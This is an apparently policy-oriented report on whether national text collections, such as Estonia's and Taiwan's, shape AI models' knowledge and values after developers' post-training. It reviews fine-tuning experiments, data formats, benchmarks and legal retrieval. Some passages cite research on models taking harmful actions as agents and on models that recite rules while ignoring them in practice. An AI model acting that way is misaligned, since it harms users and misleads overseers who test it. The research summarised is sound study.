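| Profit | All ambiguous | 5% | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the Charter | 38% | 46% |
| Neither | 2% favour the Charter | 77% | 9% |

Training on the 164 examples cut the model's adherence to the Charter from 90% to 13%, only slightly above the 5% of a model never trained on documents about it. Using a billion tokens of Charter documents instead of 190 million raised adherence after the same 164 examples only to 17%.

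The profit documents had a more lasting effect. After 164 examples in favour of the Charter, the model trained on these documents still chose the cheapest crew more often than the one the Charter favoured, while the model without documents followed the Charter 77% of the time. Baines and colleagues found this much resistance to contrary examples in only one of the models they tested.

The paper gives three different token counts for the same 164 conflicting examples: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000. Each example has between 300 and 1,200 tokens, so the full set contains between about 49,000 and 197,000. A count of 80,000 is consistent with one pass through the examples if they average about 490 tokens. The model was trained on each example twice, so 180,000 may count both passes. The basis for 45,000 is unclear, since it is below the minimum for the full set.

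All of these figures include text the model did not learn to produce. Fine-tuning trained it only on the clerk's answers, which make up about 2% of each example, or roughly 1,600 tokens if the total is 80,000. The 190 million tokens of documents consist of about 47.5 million tokens of distinct text that the model was trained on four times. A token from a document is also not equivalent to a token from an example, because a document describes how clerks behave, while an example shows the model exactly what to write when it receives the task.

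The models still recited the Charter after they had stopped following it. In a quiz on its rules, the model trained on the 164 conflicting examples did about as well as the one that wasn't. When asked how it would choose a crew, it listed the Charter's criteria, and on general questions it was about as likely as the other model to say it preferred following rules to maximising profit. If a ministry tested a model by asking it to describe Estonian values, the model could therefore give excellent answers and still ignore those values when giving advice.

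Changing the training method weakened the documents' effect too. The team trained another model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct choices, instead of example answers. The rewarded choices were still consistent with both motives. But when the model answered without written reasoning, training on the Charter documents made a difference of only 8 percentage points, and the model mostly chose the cheapest crew. When it could reason in writing first, it sometimes quoted phrases from the Charter and still chose the cheapest crew.

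### When later training leaves a subject out

The effect of documents may last unless later training covers the same subject, which would fit many of these results. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the documents concerned deception and the pursuit of power, while the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous information. The ambiguous voyages did not cover motive, but the 164 conflicting ones did. In the Llama 2 experiment, the shift caused by scripted Chinese news remained after English fine-tuning, which probably contained little about Chinese politics.

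Baines and colleagues ran two experiments that test this explanation more directly. In the first, every fine-tuning example followed the Charter, but two of its seven rules never decided the outcome, so the model could learn to apply them only from the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed these two rules 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For a smaller Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Some of the documents' effect therefore survived fine-tuning that gave no guidance on these rules, but the models still often broke both.

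The second experiment used documents about "Python 4", an invented version of the programming language. The documents taught eight unusual rules, and the fine-tuning examples then demonstrated four of them. The models used the other four less as fine-tuning went on, although they should have kept using them if the explanation were right. The rate fell from 75% to 50% in the largest model and from 48% to 9% in the smallest.

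The animal experiment does not fit either, since training on 5,000 examples about other subjects erased the documents' advantage. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect the order of training, because they added documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues started from a base model. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh also started from a base model in another experiment, and ordinary fine-tuning still greatly reduced its compassion score. The quantity of text is a more plausible reason, since their documents contained about 5 million tokens and even the late version of the Alignment Pretraining experiment used 500 million.

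Training examples may also teach a model by leaving a subject out. Hundreds of Python 4 programs that don't use a feature could teach the model that the feature is optional. The animal test partly rewards a model for raising animal welfare when the question doesn't mention it, while ordinary examples show an assistant answering only the question. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would account for both exceptions.

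Documents can soften the effect of examples that contradict them, so the other half of the explanation is also too strong. Baines and colleagues repeated part of Li and colleagues' work, which used documents and fine-tuning to discourage a model from harmful actions when it works as an agent. With no contrary examples, a model trained on both took harmful actions in 6% of tests, compared with 44% for a model that was only fine-tuned. When 2% of the examples encouraged such actions, the rates rose to 31% with the documents and 65% without them. When 20% did, the rate with the documents reached 67%, the same as before any of this training.

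Later training seems to weaken the effect of documents in any situation that resembles its examples. The effect fades quickly if the examples contradict the documents and more slowly if they only omit what the documents taught. A large number of documents appears to slow the loss.

A developer's examples can also affect a model's behaviour far beyond their subject. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's training on realistic scenarios improved behaviour in areas the scenarios did not cover. A company's training could therefore change the advice a model gives an Estonian family, even if none of the examples are about Estonian family life.

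### Notice periods, letters and assisted dying

This account leads to different predictions for different kinds of national text. What a model has learned about obscure local law, such as the notice period for a lease in Tallinn, should mostly survive. A global developer has little reason to write training examples about Estonian notice periods, and almost none to contradict the statute. Models also kept their knowledge of the Charter after they stopped acting on it.

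Fine-tuning is more likely to change whether the model applies the Estonian rule than whether it can state it. If the fine-tuning examples about leases mostly use American law, the model may learn to use American law for leases even though it can still state the Estonian rule. Something similar may explain why instruction-tuned models gave more American answers than their base versions. If so, naming Estonia in the question should get the model to apply the Estonian rule.

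Everyday etiquette falls in between. Suppose the tenant asks the chatbot to write to her landlord. Estonian has a formal and an informal word for "you". A model may be able to explain when Estonians use each but still write a letter that is too familiar, because post-training contains many letters and emails, most of them probably in English, which makes no such distinction. Documents should have more influence on how a model handles customs that rarely come up in ordinary assistant work, such as how many flowers to bring to an Estonian funeral.

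A published corpus will probably influence a model's position least on contested questions of rights, such as assisted dying. Developers expect these questions and train models to handle them, and even training examples collected for other purposes can change the answers, as those in WildChat did. The model could still learn from the corpus who supports assisted dying in Estonia, what arguments they use and what parliament has decided. It could then give users a better account of the Estonian debate, even if its own position, or its refusal to take one, came from the developer.

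The tenant's question about caring for her father is harder to classify. The model's knowledge of her legal duties should survive later training, as should its knowledge of the notice period. But whether it encourages her to put her own life first depends on the advice in the developer's examples. Thousands of conversations about work, friendship and money could influence that even if none of them mentions an ageing parent.

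*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the prediction about contested questions. It tested 13 open-weight models on moral dilemmas in six languages. On a set with reference answers from native speakers of each language, the models scored 0.75 out of 1 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The researchers also analysed the reasoning of the best-performing model. It relied mainly on weighing the consequences of an action in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and every other language tested except Hindi.

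Farid and colleagues also traced models' answers to similar passages in training data. The sources varied considerably between languages, much more than the style of moral reasoning did. Text in a country's own language is therefore not enough to give a model that country's moral outlook. But the study cannot show whether the shared style of reasoning comes from post-training or from the English text that dominates pretraining.

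None of the experiments described here used a national corpus, so these predictions remain untested. An Estonian university could test them by training one copy of an open-weight base model on the national corpus and another on the same amount of unrelated Estonian text, then giving both the same post-training. For the post-training, it could use a public set of instruction examples that both Tice et al. and Baines et al. used. The test should include requests for practical help as well as questions about Estonian law and custom, because a model can describe these correctly but fail to apply them when giving help.

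### How closely do these experiments resemble commercial training?

The experiments used far less post-training than a frontier model receives. Brazilek and Tidmarsh stopped at 5,000 examples. Baines and colleagues gave their models about a tenth of the post-training tokens used for OLMo 3, an open model, before teaching them to assign crews. Tice and colleagues used millions of conversations but left out the long reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks now common at large companies. That stage may matter a great deal because, according to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of such documents tended to disappear during training for reasoning.

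The documents in these experiments were also much more uniform than a national corpus. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents for each matching test question, all with the same moral. Estonian newspapers, court rulings and parliamentary debates express conflicting views about immigration and family duties, so they teach a model conflicting values. For both reasons, these results probably overstate how much of a country's outlook would survive in a commercial model.

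Frontier models, however, may learn more from documents because they are larger. Baines and colleagues found that documents never influenced a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. After training on 190 million tokens of Charter documents and only ambiguous examples, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model followed the Charter 75% of the time and GLM-4.5-Air did so 90% of the time. But size gave little protection against contrary examples, which reduced the two models' adherence to 5% and 13%. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

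Evidence from commercial models is mixed. ChatGPT describes China more favourably in Chinese, which suggests but does not prove that some political attitudes from documents survive a company's full training. Anthropic's documents about Claude's character improved Claude's behaviour in situations that its training did not cover, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. But Anthropic also writes fine-tuning examples that agree with its documents, which a government cannot do for its own corpus without the developer's help.

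## Which kinds of data are most worth publishing?

Governments have mostly published documents, and later training can weaken what a model learns from them. They could also publish data for that later training, such as questions with example answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. Two other kinds of data can be useful without being added to the training data. A benchmark can show a developer where its model is weak, and a chatbot can consult a well-organised collection of official law.

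### One inheritance rule, written four ways

Suppose a small country's succession act protects children whose parents cut them out of a will. A ministry could publish this invented rule in four forms:

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Statute | "Section 12. A child who receives nothing under a parent's will may claim from the heirs, in money, half the value of the share the child would have received without a will." |
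| Question with its answer | A man writes that his widowed mother left everything to his sister, her only other child, and asks whether he gets anything. The answer tells him that he can claim a quarter of the estate's value from his sister, because he would have inherited half without a will, and cites section 12. |
| Preference pair | A widower asks whether to leave everything to the daughter who cared for him. Both answers explain his son's claim correctly. The preferred answer suggests talking to both children first, and the rejected one tells him that the decision is his alone. |
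| Test item | "A widower with two children leaves his whole estate of €120,000 to his daughter. How much can his son claim?" The options are €0, €30,000, €60,000 and €120,000. |

A model that has learned the statute still has to recognise that it applies to the man's case, and the question and its answer demonstrate that step. Both answers in the preference pair get the law right, so the pair can only change the advice the model gives. If the rejected answer had misstated the son's claim, the pair would have taught the model the rule instead.

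The correct answer to the test item is €30,000, and the wrong options help diagnose errors. A model that chooses €60,000 has probably confused the son's claim with the share he would get if there were no will. One that chooses €0 may be applying the law of a country where parents can disinherit their children. Asking the question with and without the country's name, as in LocQA, would show which error the model is making.

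The statute can serve both as training text and as a page for a chatbot to look up, which makes five kinds of data in all:

| Data | Where it can have an effect | What it can change | What would make a developer use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Pretraining and midtraining | Language and factual knowledge | Clean text on subjects the web covers badly, under a clear licence |
| Questions with answers | Midtraining and supervised fine-tuning | How a model applies what it knows, which country it assumes, and the positions it takes | Expert checking, and a shortage of examples in that language |
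| Preference judgements | Preference optimisation | Style, and values if the two answers differ in them | Many judgements, on answers the developer may legally train on |
| Benchmark | Evaluation, and through it the choice of training data | Which weaknesses the developer notices | Automatic marking, and scores that leave room for improvement |
| Official law to look up | Retrieval | Accuracy and citations on current law | Open access, and pages that search tools can find and read |

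### Little local material reaches the later stages

Developers' existing datasets suggest where a small contribution would add most. Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, used a language model to tag 5.6 million samples from ten public datasets (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, *The Culture Funnel*, 2026). The tags recorded each sample's subject, the place it concerned, and whether it had cultural content, such as a holiday, a local dish or a social norm.

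| Dataset | Training stage | Samples with cultural content | Legal samples | Legal samples with cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% | 70,449 | 58% |
| Dolci Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 12% | 11,169 | 21% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference optimisation | 18% | 830 | 15% |
| OpenThoughts | Fine-tuning for reasoning | 0.8% | 15 | 0% |

Legal text makes up 8% of the pretraining sample but only 0.7% of the supervised fine-tuning sample, where a smaller share of it has any cultural content. Of the 1.5 million prompts in the fine-tuning sample, only about 2,300 are legal prompts with cultural content, for all countries combined. The Colombian legal benchmark described earlier has 1,042 questions, so a single country's lawyers could add noticeably to that total.

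The overall decline is probably smaller than the table suggests. Sahu and colleagues tagged whole documents from the pretraining data but only the prompts from the later datasets, and a long document is more likely to mention a place or custom. They also took 10,000 documents from each language other than English, which gives small languages far more weight than they have in ordinary training. The decline is also uneven. UltraFeedback has a larger share of cultural content than Dolci, mainly because 42% of Dolci's prompts are about mathematics.

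People also disagree about what counts as cultural. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.24 for French to 0.57 for Korean among three human annotators, and from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi between the tagging model and the human majority. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but disagreement alone can't explain a fall from 65% to below 1%.

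Fine-tuning data can contain plenty of local content. The Aya Dataset, which volunteers in many countries wrote for supervised fine-tuning, has cultural content in 68% of its samples. Sahu and colleagues also found that adding languages to a dataset widens the range of places it covers without raising its overall share of cultural content. A government would therefore gain much more by asking its residents to write new questions than by translating an existing English dataset into its own language.

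### What selected local text added to one model

Raw text can have more effect if a developer selects the most relevant part and uses it late in training. *Marco-MoE* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Alibaba did this for an open-weight model family covering 29 languages. The team used a language model to rate web documents for quality and predict each one's country of origin, then kept highly rated documents whose predicted country matched their language. For some languages with little text, the team also rephrased these documents or turned them into questions and answers.

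The team also asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to break broad cultural themes into detailed topics, then generated multiple-choice questions about them. To test the combined data, it trained an existing model with 4 billion parameters further, in a run of 10 billion tokens. Scores rose on three tests of local knowledge:

| Test | Before | With cultural and regional data |
|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE (many countries) | 62.3% | 63.5% |
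| IndoMMLU (Indonesia) | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| TurkishMMLU (Turkey) | 60.1% | 64.0% |

The gains are modest, and some of them may come from practice at multiple-choice questions, since the added data and the tests share that format. The team did not report the effects of the documents and the questions separately.

Selected documents made up 25% of the final models' last 500 billion pretraining tokens, and the generated questions made up almost 10%. Together they come to about 174 billion tokens, or some 6 billion per language other than English if the team divided them evenly. A national corpus of 1.1 billion tokens would add usefully to such a mixture, but it would still need to pass the selection. A filter that matches countries to languages might reject what Estonia's residents write in Russian or what the Welsh write in English.

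A government could improve on the generated questions. Their topics came from an American model, which may contain little information about a small country's customs and may repeat outsiders' clichés about them. Questions that local teachers or lawyers wrote and checked would not have this weakness.

### Questions with answers

Examples for supervised fine-tuning had the strongest effect on values in the experiments described earlier, and they can also show a model how to apply a rule. They need not be about law or tradition. Sahu and colleagues asked 81 people in several countries where they most needed AI to be more culturally aware, and the respondents chose creative writing, translation and messages. A useful Estonian collection would therefore include letters to landlords as well as questions about landlords' duties.

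Developers use examples written by outsiders. Dolci draws partly on existing fine-tuning datasets, and the Alibaba team took much of its instruction data from public collections. But a dataset that improves one model can make another worse. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Language Models* (Masoud, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for measurable features of fine-tuning data that predict how well a model will do on tests of cultural knowledge, values and norms.

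The researchers took 9 to 13 datasets in each of Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, and measured how varied the wording was, how rich the vocabulary was, how similar the examples were in meaning and how clearly they fell into groups. They then used principal component analysis to reduce these measurements to three scores per dataset. The first score mostly reflected similarity of meaning, the second mostly reflected variety of wording, and the third reflected different features in each language. The researchers fine-tuned three small models, from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, on each dataset.

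No score predicted the results in every case. In Arabic, the first score correlated at 0.85 with Llama's results on a test of cultural knowledge, and the second correlated at 0.78 with DeepSeek's results on a test of values. In Chinese, the third correlated at 0.62 with Llama's results on a test of moral norms. Some of these estimates are very imprecise because there were so few datasets. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the Chinese result runs from 0.12 to 0.86.

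Masoud and colleagues then tested whether the scores could help select examples. From each of five datasets per language, they took examples that ranked high on a score, examples that ranked low, and a random selection of the same size, usually about 2,000. They trained all three models on each selection. In Japanese, examples that ranked high on the first score did better than random ones in eight of 15 comparisons and worse in one.

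In Arabic, examples that ranked high on the third score beat random ones in nine comparisons, but examples that ranked low did so in eight, so it is unclear which property helped. The same selection from CIDAR, an Arabic instruction dataset, raised the DeepSeek model's results and lowered Llama's by about as much. A ministry therefore can't design one set of examples that will suit every developer. It would do better to publish a varied collection, with enough information about each example for developers to choose their own.

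Such labels may help in training too. Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned a base model with 3.35 billion parameters on 3.1 million examples, once without labels and once with labels for culture, subject, task, place and language. They removed many of the labels at random so the model would not depend on them. With labels, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 73.4% on NormAd, a test of social norms, and by 6 points on BBQ, which tests for stereotypes. It fell by 1 point on BLEnD, which tests everyday cultural facts. Labels can help a model use what an example contains, but they don't supply missing facts. The experiment added all five kinds of label together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the cultural ones.

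Training on only the cultural examples worked much less well. When the researchers took a finished assistant and trained it further on the 15% of examples with cultural content, its NormAd score rose by 0.2 points and its mathematics score fell by 5. A developer would have good reason to mix local examples into its usual data instead of adding them in a separate stage.

Country labels could matter most in languages that several countries share. Among the cultural samples in CulturaX that mention a location, 74% of those in Portuguese concern Brazil and 11% Portugal, while 63% of those in German concern Germany and 9% Austria. An Austrian ministry that publishes questions about inheritance should label each one with the country. It should also include some questions that don't name a country, with answers that ask where the user lives. Otherwise the model might learn to answer Germans' questions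 with Austrian law.

### Votes on which answer is better

France publishes preference judgements. On compar:IA, a website run by the Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. By February 2026, the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with 89% of the data in French (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). The team is extending the site to other European languages, starting with Danish, and aims to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each.

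Despite the site's open licence, developers may not train on the answers of proprietary models, which made up 29 of the 104 models available, or on those of some open-weight models. The prompts are still useful because developers can generate their own answers to them. In October 2025 the team surveyed people who had requested the data. Only 25 replied, most of them academics, and about a third used it mainly to train models. The team thanks AI labs for reusing the data but doesn't name them, so the effect on frontier models is unknown.

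Models may also learn little about French values from French voters. Termignon and colleagues warn that people tend to favour answers that are longer, sound more confident or use more emojis. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines the effects of formatting, length and vocabulary in 137,293 French-language comparisons with a clear winner. If most votes depend on such features, training on them will mainly change a model's style, as it did in the earlier experiments with popular preference datasets.

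The site does not ask where voters live, so the data cannot separate the preferences of people in France from those of French speakers in Belgium or Quebec. Law and justice account for only 3.5% of the topics assigned to prompts, and users have reason to avoid private matters because the site may publish what they type. A government that wanted to influence advice about inheritance would have to commission pairs of equally well-written, correct answers, like the pair about the widower. It would also have to persuade developers to adopt its view of family duty, which is harder than persuading them to correct a legal error.

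### Tests that developers choose to report

A benchmark can influence a model without entering its training data, because developers such as the K2 Team use test scores to decide what to train on. The Alibaba team checked that its cultural data worked by using the Turkish and Indonesian tests, which other researchers had built.

The Alibaba team also reported results on tests for Greece and Kazakhstan. Its larger base model scored 70.3% on GreekMMLU and 62.6% on KazakhMMLU, slightly ahead of a competing Qwen model on each. A test from a country of about ten million people can therefore get the attention of a developer that wants to demonstrate its multilingual skill.

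Frontier developers report on fewer local tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has sections on two multilingual benchmarks, GMMLU and MILU, which is in Indian languages. The earlier Claude Fable 5 scored 93.2% on GMMLU, 92.9% on MILU and 90.5% on INCLUDE, according to a summary in Hacker News' *System Card* thread. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.4% on Global PIQA, a test of common sense in more than 100 languages, according to timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) included only one multilingual test in its main results, MMMLU, which Jiang and colleagues class as a general test rather than a cultural one.

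An average over many languages can hide a failure in one. If a test weighted 100 languages equally and a model's score in Icelandic fell by 50 points, the average would fall by only half a point. Iceland could contribute questions to an international test, which developers are more likely to run, and it could publish the Icelandic scores itself. It should make the questions difficult, because a developer learns little from a test on which its model already scores above 90%. Models had far more room to improve on written questions about Colombian law than on multiple-choice ones, though written answers are harder to mark.

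Once a test is public, developers may train on it, deliberately or by accident. Masoud and colleagues used ArabicMMLU, originally a benchmark, as one of their fine-tuning datasets. Training on a test can teach a model useful facts, but its later scores on the same questions no longer show how well it answers new ones. A ministry that wants both to teach models and to test them could publish half its questions with answers and keep the other half private. German researchers kept all the cases and solutions private for GPBam, a set of 81 public-law exam cases.

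### How much does looking up the law help?

Access to official law improves a model's answers only on some questions. In *GAIus*, Matak and Chudziak (2025) gave models a tool for finding articles of the Polish Civil Code, then tested them on multiple-choice questions from entrance exams for legal training. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 31% without the tool and 86% with it.

*GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller gains on the German exam cases. Each case requires an essay that identifies the legal issues, finds the rules and applies them to the facts, and the reference solutions average about 7,000 words. Giving seven models statutes from a search system raised their essay scores by at most 4.1 points out of 100, and three of the models did not improve significantly under any search method.

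Poor search was only part of the reason. The best system found 24% of the provisions cited in the reference solutions. When the researchers supplied nearly all of those provisions, every model improved by only 2 to 6 points. An essay cites 52 provisions on average, so a model that has the right texts still has to work out how they fit together.

Zubaer and colleagues also asked 32 models to recite provisions from memory. The models that recited them more accurately also wrote better essays without search (correlation 0.92). Reading statutes during training may help a model reason about them in ways that a quick search cannot. But more capable models may be better at both tasks, and the team does not claim that one causes the other.

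The Polish result is a better guide to the son's inheritance claim, because section 12 answers his question almost by itself. But newer models may gain less from better search than GPT-4o-mini did. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026), the model's accuracy on a Polish legal exam was already at its ceiling, so the exam could not show whether better search helped. A model is less likely to have memorized a small state's law than Poland's, so search can add more.

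Access to the text of a law also affects how accurately a model cites it. *GRACE* (2026) tested a small model that researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions about Canadian law with the relevant act in front of it. The text did not support 19.5% of the model's citations when it had the act, and 83.2% when it did not. Examples that always quote a statute can teach a model to cite one even when it has none to consult. A ministry that publishes such examples should include some whose answers state that the law could not be checked.

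The form of the official text also matters. Zubaer and colleagues cite research on German employment contracts in which full legal texts helped models only moderately, while condensed guidelines for examining a clause helped more. A government could publish each section of the succession act on its own page, with a plain-language explanation and links to the sections it depends on. The page should also give the start and end dates for each version, since the law in force when a parent died may determine what a child can claim.

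### What to pay for first

For a country with its own language, such as Estonia, official law in a readable form is the best data to fund first. It can improve models' answers without any developer's agreement, and developers can later use the same pages in pretraining. The next best is a set of a few thousand questions with expert answers. These cost far more per word than existing documents, but they fill a larger gap in developers' data, and the ministry can keep some unpublished to test models.

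Austria and New Zealand should publish the test first, because models may already know much of the two countries' law but fail to apply it. Developers could see what to fix by comparing scores on questions with and without the country's name, and could fix it using example answers in which the model asks where the user lives.

Question-answer pairs and preference pairs pose a problem for the governments that care most about values. They reach the stages where developers set a model's positions, but developers also control those stages most closely. A developer can check an answer about section 12 against the statute, but it has no similar check for advice on whether a father should treat his children equally. It would have to decide whether the ministry's advice reflects the views of the country's families.

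## What have Estonia and Taiwan gained by opening national text collections?

Estonia and Taiwan have each opened billions of words to AI developers, mostly as raw documents. Estonia wants foreign models to use its language well, and Taiwan also wants models that reflect its view of the world. Both collections have grown quickly, but neither government has published evidence that a foreign model improved because of them.

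### Estonia offers its corpus to Meta

Linguists began collecting texts for the Estonian National Corpus at the University of Tartu in 1998. The corpus grew from under 0.6 billion words in 2013 to 3.8 billion in 2023, according to Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik in *Small Languages, Big Models*. About 60% of it comes from the media, and the rest includes EU legislation, fiction, academic papers and forum comments.

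Early in 2025, Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs announced that it would give Meta access to the country's text collection. The minister, Liisa Pakosta, argued on public radio that Estonian would survive only if AI could use it, and called its survival a constitutional objective. ERR News reported that when she was asked what Meta would pay, she said payment was not the point. She wanted Meta to build Estonian into all its applications, which would require some work from the company.

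That evening the ministry clarified that it had no separate deal with Meta. A week later Arvi Tavast, director of the Institute of the Estonian Language, which manages the corpus, explained in ERR News' *EKI* that Meta had no privileged access because the terms are the same for everyone, and that the state has no mechanism for selling the data. He also said the institute and the ministry had spent years trying to persuade Meta to take the corpus, which the company had not sought. As quoted in Eesti Elu's *Language Sovereignty in an Age of Technological Colonialism*, Tavast said that Estonia had been approaching major developers since 2020, "so far, without success".

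Tavast also believes that the largest developers have probably already processed much more Estonian text than the corpus contains. He cannot see their data, but the public FineWeb2 dataset alone contains more Estonian text than the corpus. Every word in the corpus has grammatical labels, which ordinary web pages lack, but Tavast points out that language models now learn from raw text without them. If he is right, the release gave developers clearer terms of use and some text they lacked, but probably did little to make their models more fluent in Estonian.

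The institute has since set a higher target of 15 billion words. *Advancing Language Resources* (Aedmaa and Uiboaed, 2025) reports that it had collected 8.03 billion, or 54%, by November 2025. About 3.8 billion of these came from the existing corpus and about as many from other web data, so developers could crawl much of the new material themselves. The institute also lists the National Library and the National Archives as sources, and these are more likely to hold text that developers lack. It names Meta and the French company Mistral AI as collaboration partners, but does not state that either has trained a model on the data.

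Its interests now extend beyond grammar. The programme for DigiTS's *AI-teh seminars* at the University of Tartu lists an October 2026 talk, "Aligned to Whom?", by Krister Kruusmaa, the institute's "AI Alignment Lead".

### Taiwan starts with very little text

Taiwan's goal was political from the start. Lin Yi-jing, then deputy minister of digital affairs, wanted models that reflect "Taiwan's cultural and political perspectives", the Taipei Times reports. Officials worry that models learn Chinese mainly from mainland text. One official gave the example of *tudou*, which means "potato" in China and "peanut" in Taiwan, according to mashdigi's *The Department of Data Science and Technology has launched the Beta version*.

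Taiwan's government had published about 50,000 datasets, but only about 1,000 contained full text. The Control Yuan (監察院), a watchdog that investigates the government, criticised the lack of planning. It found that the state's language model project, TAIDE, had only 58 public-sector datasets to train on.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs, or MODA, opened the Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus on 24 December 2025. MODA's *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online!* reports contributions from more than 200 agencies, including the education ministry's dictionaries of Mandarin, Taiwanese and Hakka. The corpus has grown more than tenfold since then:

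| Date | Tokens | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (launch) | 600 million | 2,000 |
| January 2026 | 1.1 billion | not given |
| July 2026 | 1.5 billion | not given |
| August 2026 | 2 billion | 5,000 |
| December 2026 | 6.5 billion | 8,000 |

The environment ministry supplied about 3.5 billion tokens, more than half of the current total, according to 蕃新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026). This text covers research on water quality, climate and conservation. A model could learn a lot from it about Taiwan's rivers but very little about Taiwan's political perspectives. MODA's incentives favoured volume, since the rules of its 2026 contribution awards, *115 年度臺灣主權AI語料貢獻獎勵活動簡章* (2026), rank agencies by the number of tokens they supply.

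The total is also small compared with the Mandarin text that developers already have. At two tokens per word, 6.5 billion tokens would add about 0.6% to the Mandarin in FineWeb2. The share could be much higher on subjects that mainland writers seldom cover, such as Taiwanese local history.

Taiwan's smaller languages have more to gain from modest amounts of text. The Hakka Affairs Council gave the corpus about 20 million tokens in July 2026. MODA says the text includes poetry, textbooks, vocabulary lists, exam questions, speech transcripts and research reports, though the reports are probably about Hakka rather than in it. The contribution is only 0.3% of the present corpus, but few developers are likely to have exam questions in Hakka. MODA's *Taiwan AI Training Corpus* says the Council of Indigenous Peoples also contributes, but does not give the amount or languages of that council's text.

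MODA expects some of this material to affect models' judgement as well as their knowledge. The research academy Academia Sinica contributed 6.2 million tokens, including a newsletter on research ethics that MODA expects to help models "respond appropriately to ethical issues". The experiments on post-training described earlier suggest that the newsletter is unlikely to have this effect on a frontier model, whose developer trains it directly on ethical questions.

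### Can foreign developers use Taiwan's corpus?

Foreign developers may use all the text in Taiwan's collection, but on two sets of terms. Some is under Taiwan's open government data licence, which allows any use and cannot be revoked. Agencies can release the rest under a new licence for AI training only. MODA's *建構「臺灣主權 AI 訓練語料庫」地方政府語料徵集研商會議* (2026), a briefing for local governments, explains that developers must credit each dataset and label their models' output as AI-generated, but may then use the results of the training freely.

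Text under the second licence is available only by application, so web crawlers cannot collect it. The application rules, *臺灣主權 AI 訓練語料庫申請須知及使用規範* (2025), allow governments, companies, universities and individuals from Taiwan and abroad to apply. Applicants must describe their project, the model, the computing power they plan to use and the benefits they expect. MODA normally decides within seven working days.

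Several of these conditions suit a small research project better than a frontier developer. Companies rarely want to disclose which model they are training and how much computing power they are using. Users must also take reasonable steps to stop the model from producing text substantially similar to the originals. If MODA withdraws a user's access for improper use, the user must stop using text it has already downloaded, but nobody can simply delete a document from a trained model. Applicants also need a personal or business identity certificate, according to mashdigi, and a foreign company without a Taiwanese office may not have one.

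Google appears to have applied for access to the corpus, since MODA's *Government Supports AI Through Open Data* lists it among the "global AI companies" that have done so. This is the closest thing to evidence of foreign use, but an application doesn't show that Google downloaded the data or trained Gemini on it. No foreign developer has publicly said that it trained a model on the corpus.

By the end of August 2026, 59 people and organisations had applied to use Taiwan's corpus, including the computer maker ASUS, according to 三立新聞網's *資服等業者申請使用主權AI訓練語料庫 數發部擴增民間內容*. MODA invited three users to speak when it celebrated the corpus's first year in December, and all three were Taiwanese. One had trained a small model to understand local usage, another had built a customer-service system for finance, and the third had trained a Traditional Chinese model for fields such as law.

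MODA's sample application form describes a similar, fictional applicant who wants to adapt Meta's Llama 3 8B on a single graphics card, using two of the education ministry's dictionaries. This would change only the applicant's copy of Llama.

### Nobody has compared models before and after

No published study compares foreign models' knowledge of Estonia or Taiwan before and after these releases. The available tests each cover a single point in time, and they mostly concern language.

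In autumn 2025 the Institute of the Estonian Language asked 186 people to compare dictionary definitions with ones written by GPT-5, without telling them which were which. Daily Baltic's *Users favored GPT-5 definitions in direct comparisons* (2026) reports that participants preferred GPT-5's. But GPT-5 sometimes invented meanings for rare words. It defined *sabajas* as a person who follows others around, whereas the dictionary defines it as "resembling a tail in shape or movement". Nine participants thought the two definitions were equivalent, and seven preferred GPT-5's.

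Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-5 was trained on the national corpus, so Estonia cannot claim credit for the model's fluent definitions. Their fluency is consistent with Tavast's view that large developers already have plenty of Estonian text. Published texts could still help where GPT-5 made mistakes, because the dictionary gives the correct meanings of words that seldom appear elsewhere.

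Other weaknesses may have little to do with the amount of Estonian available. Language columnist Lydia Risberg asked three chatbots to fill in the missing conjunction in ten sentences, three times each. They could have used *aga* or *kuid*, which both mean "but". Daily Baltic's *AI models overwhelmingly choose Estonia’s “kuid” for “but”* (2026) reports that *kuid* was the first choice in 75% of ChatGPT's answers, 84% of Claude's and all of Gemini's, although *aga* is more common in Estonian. Ten sentences are too few to establish a general pattern, but if the models copied the frequencies in Estonian text, they should have preferred *aga*. Risberg had noticed *kuid* in many translated texts, so the preference may come from translations or from post-training.

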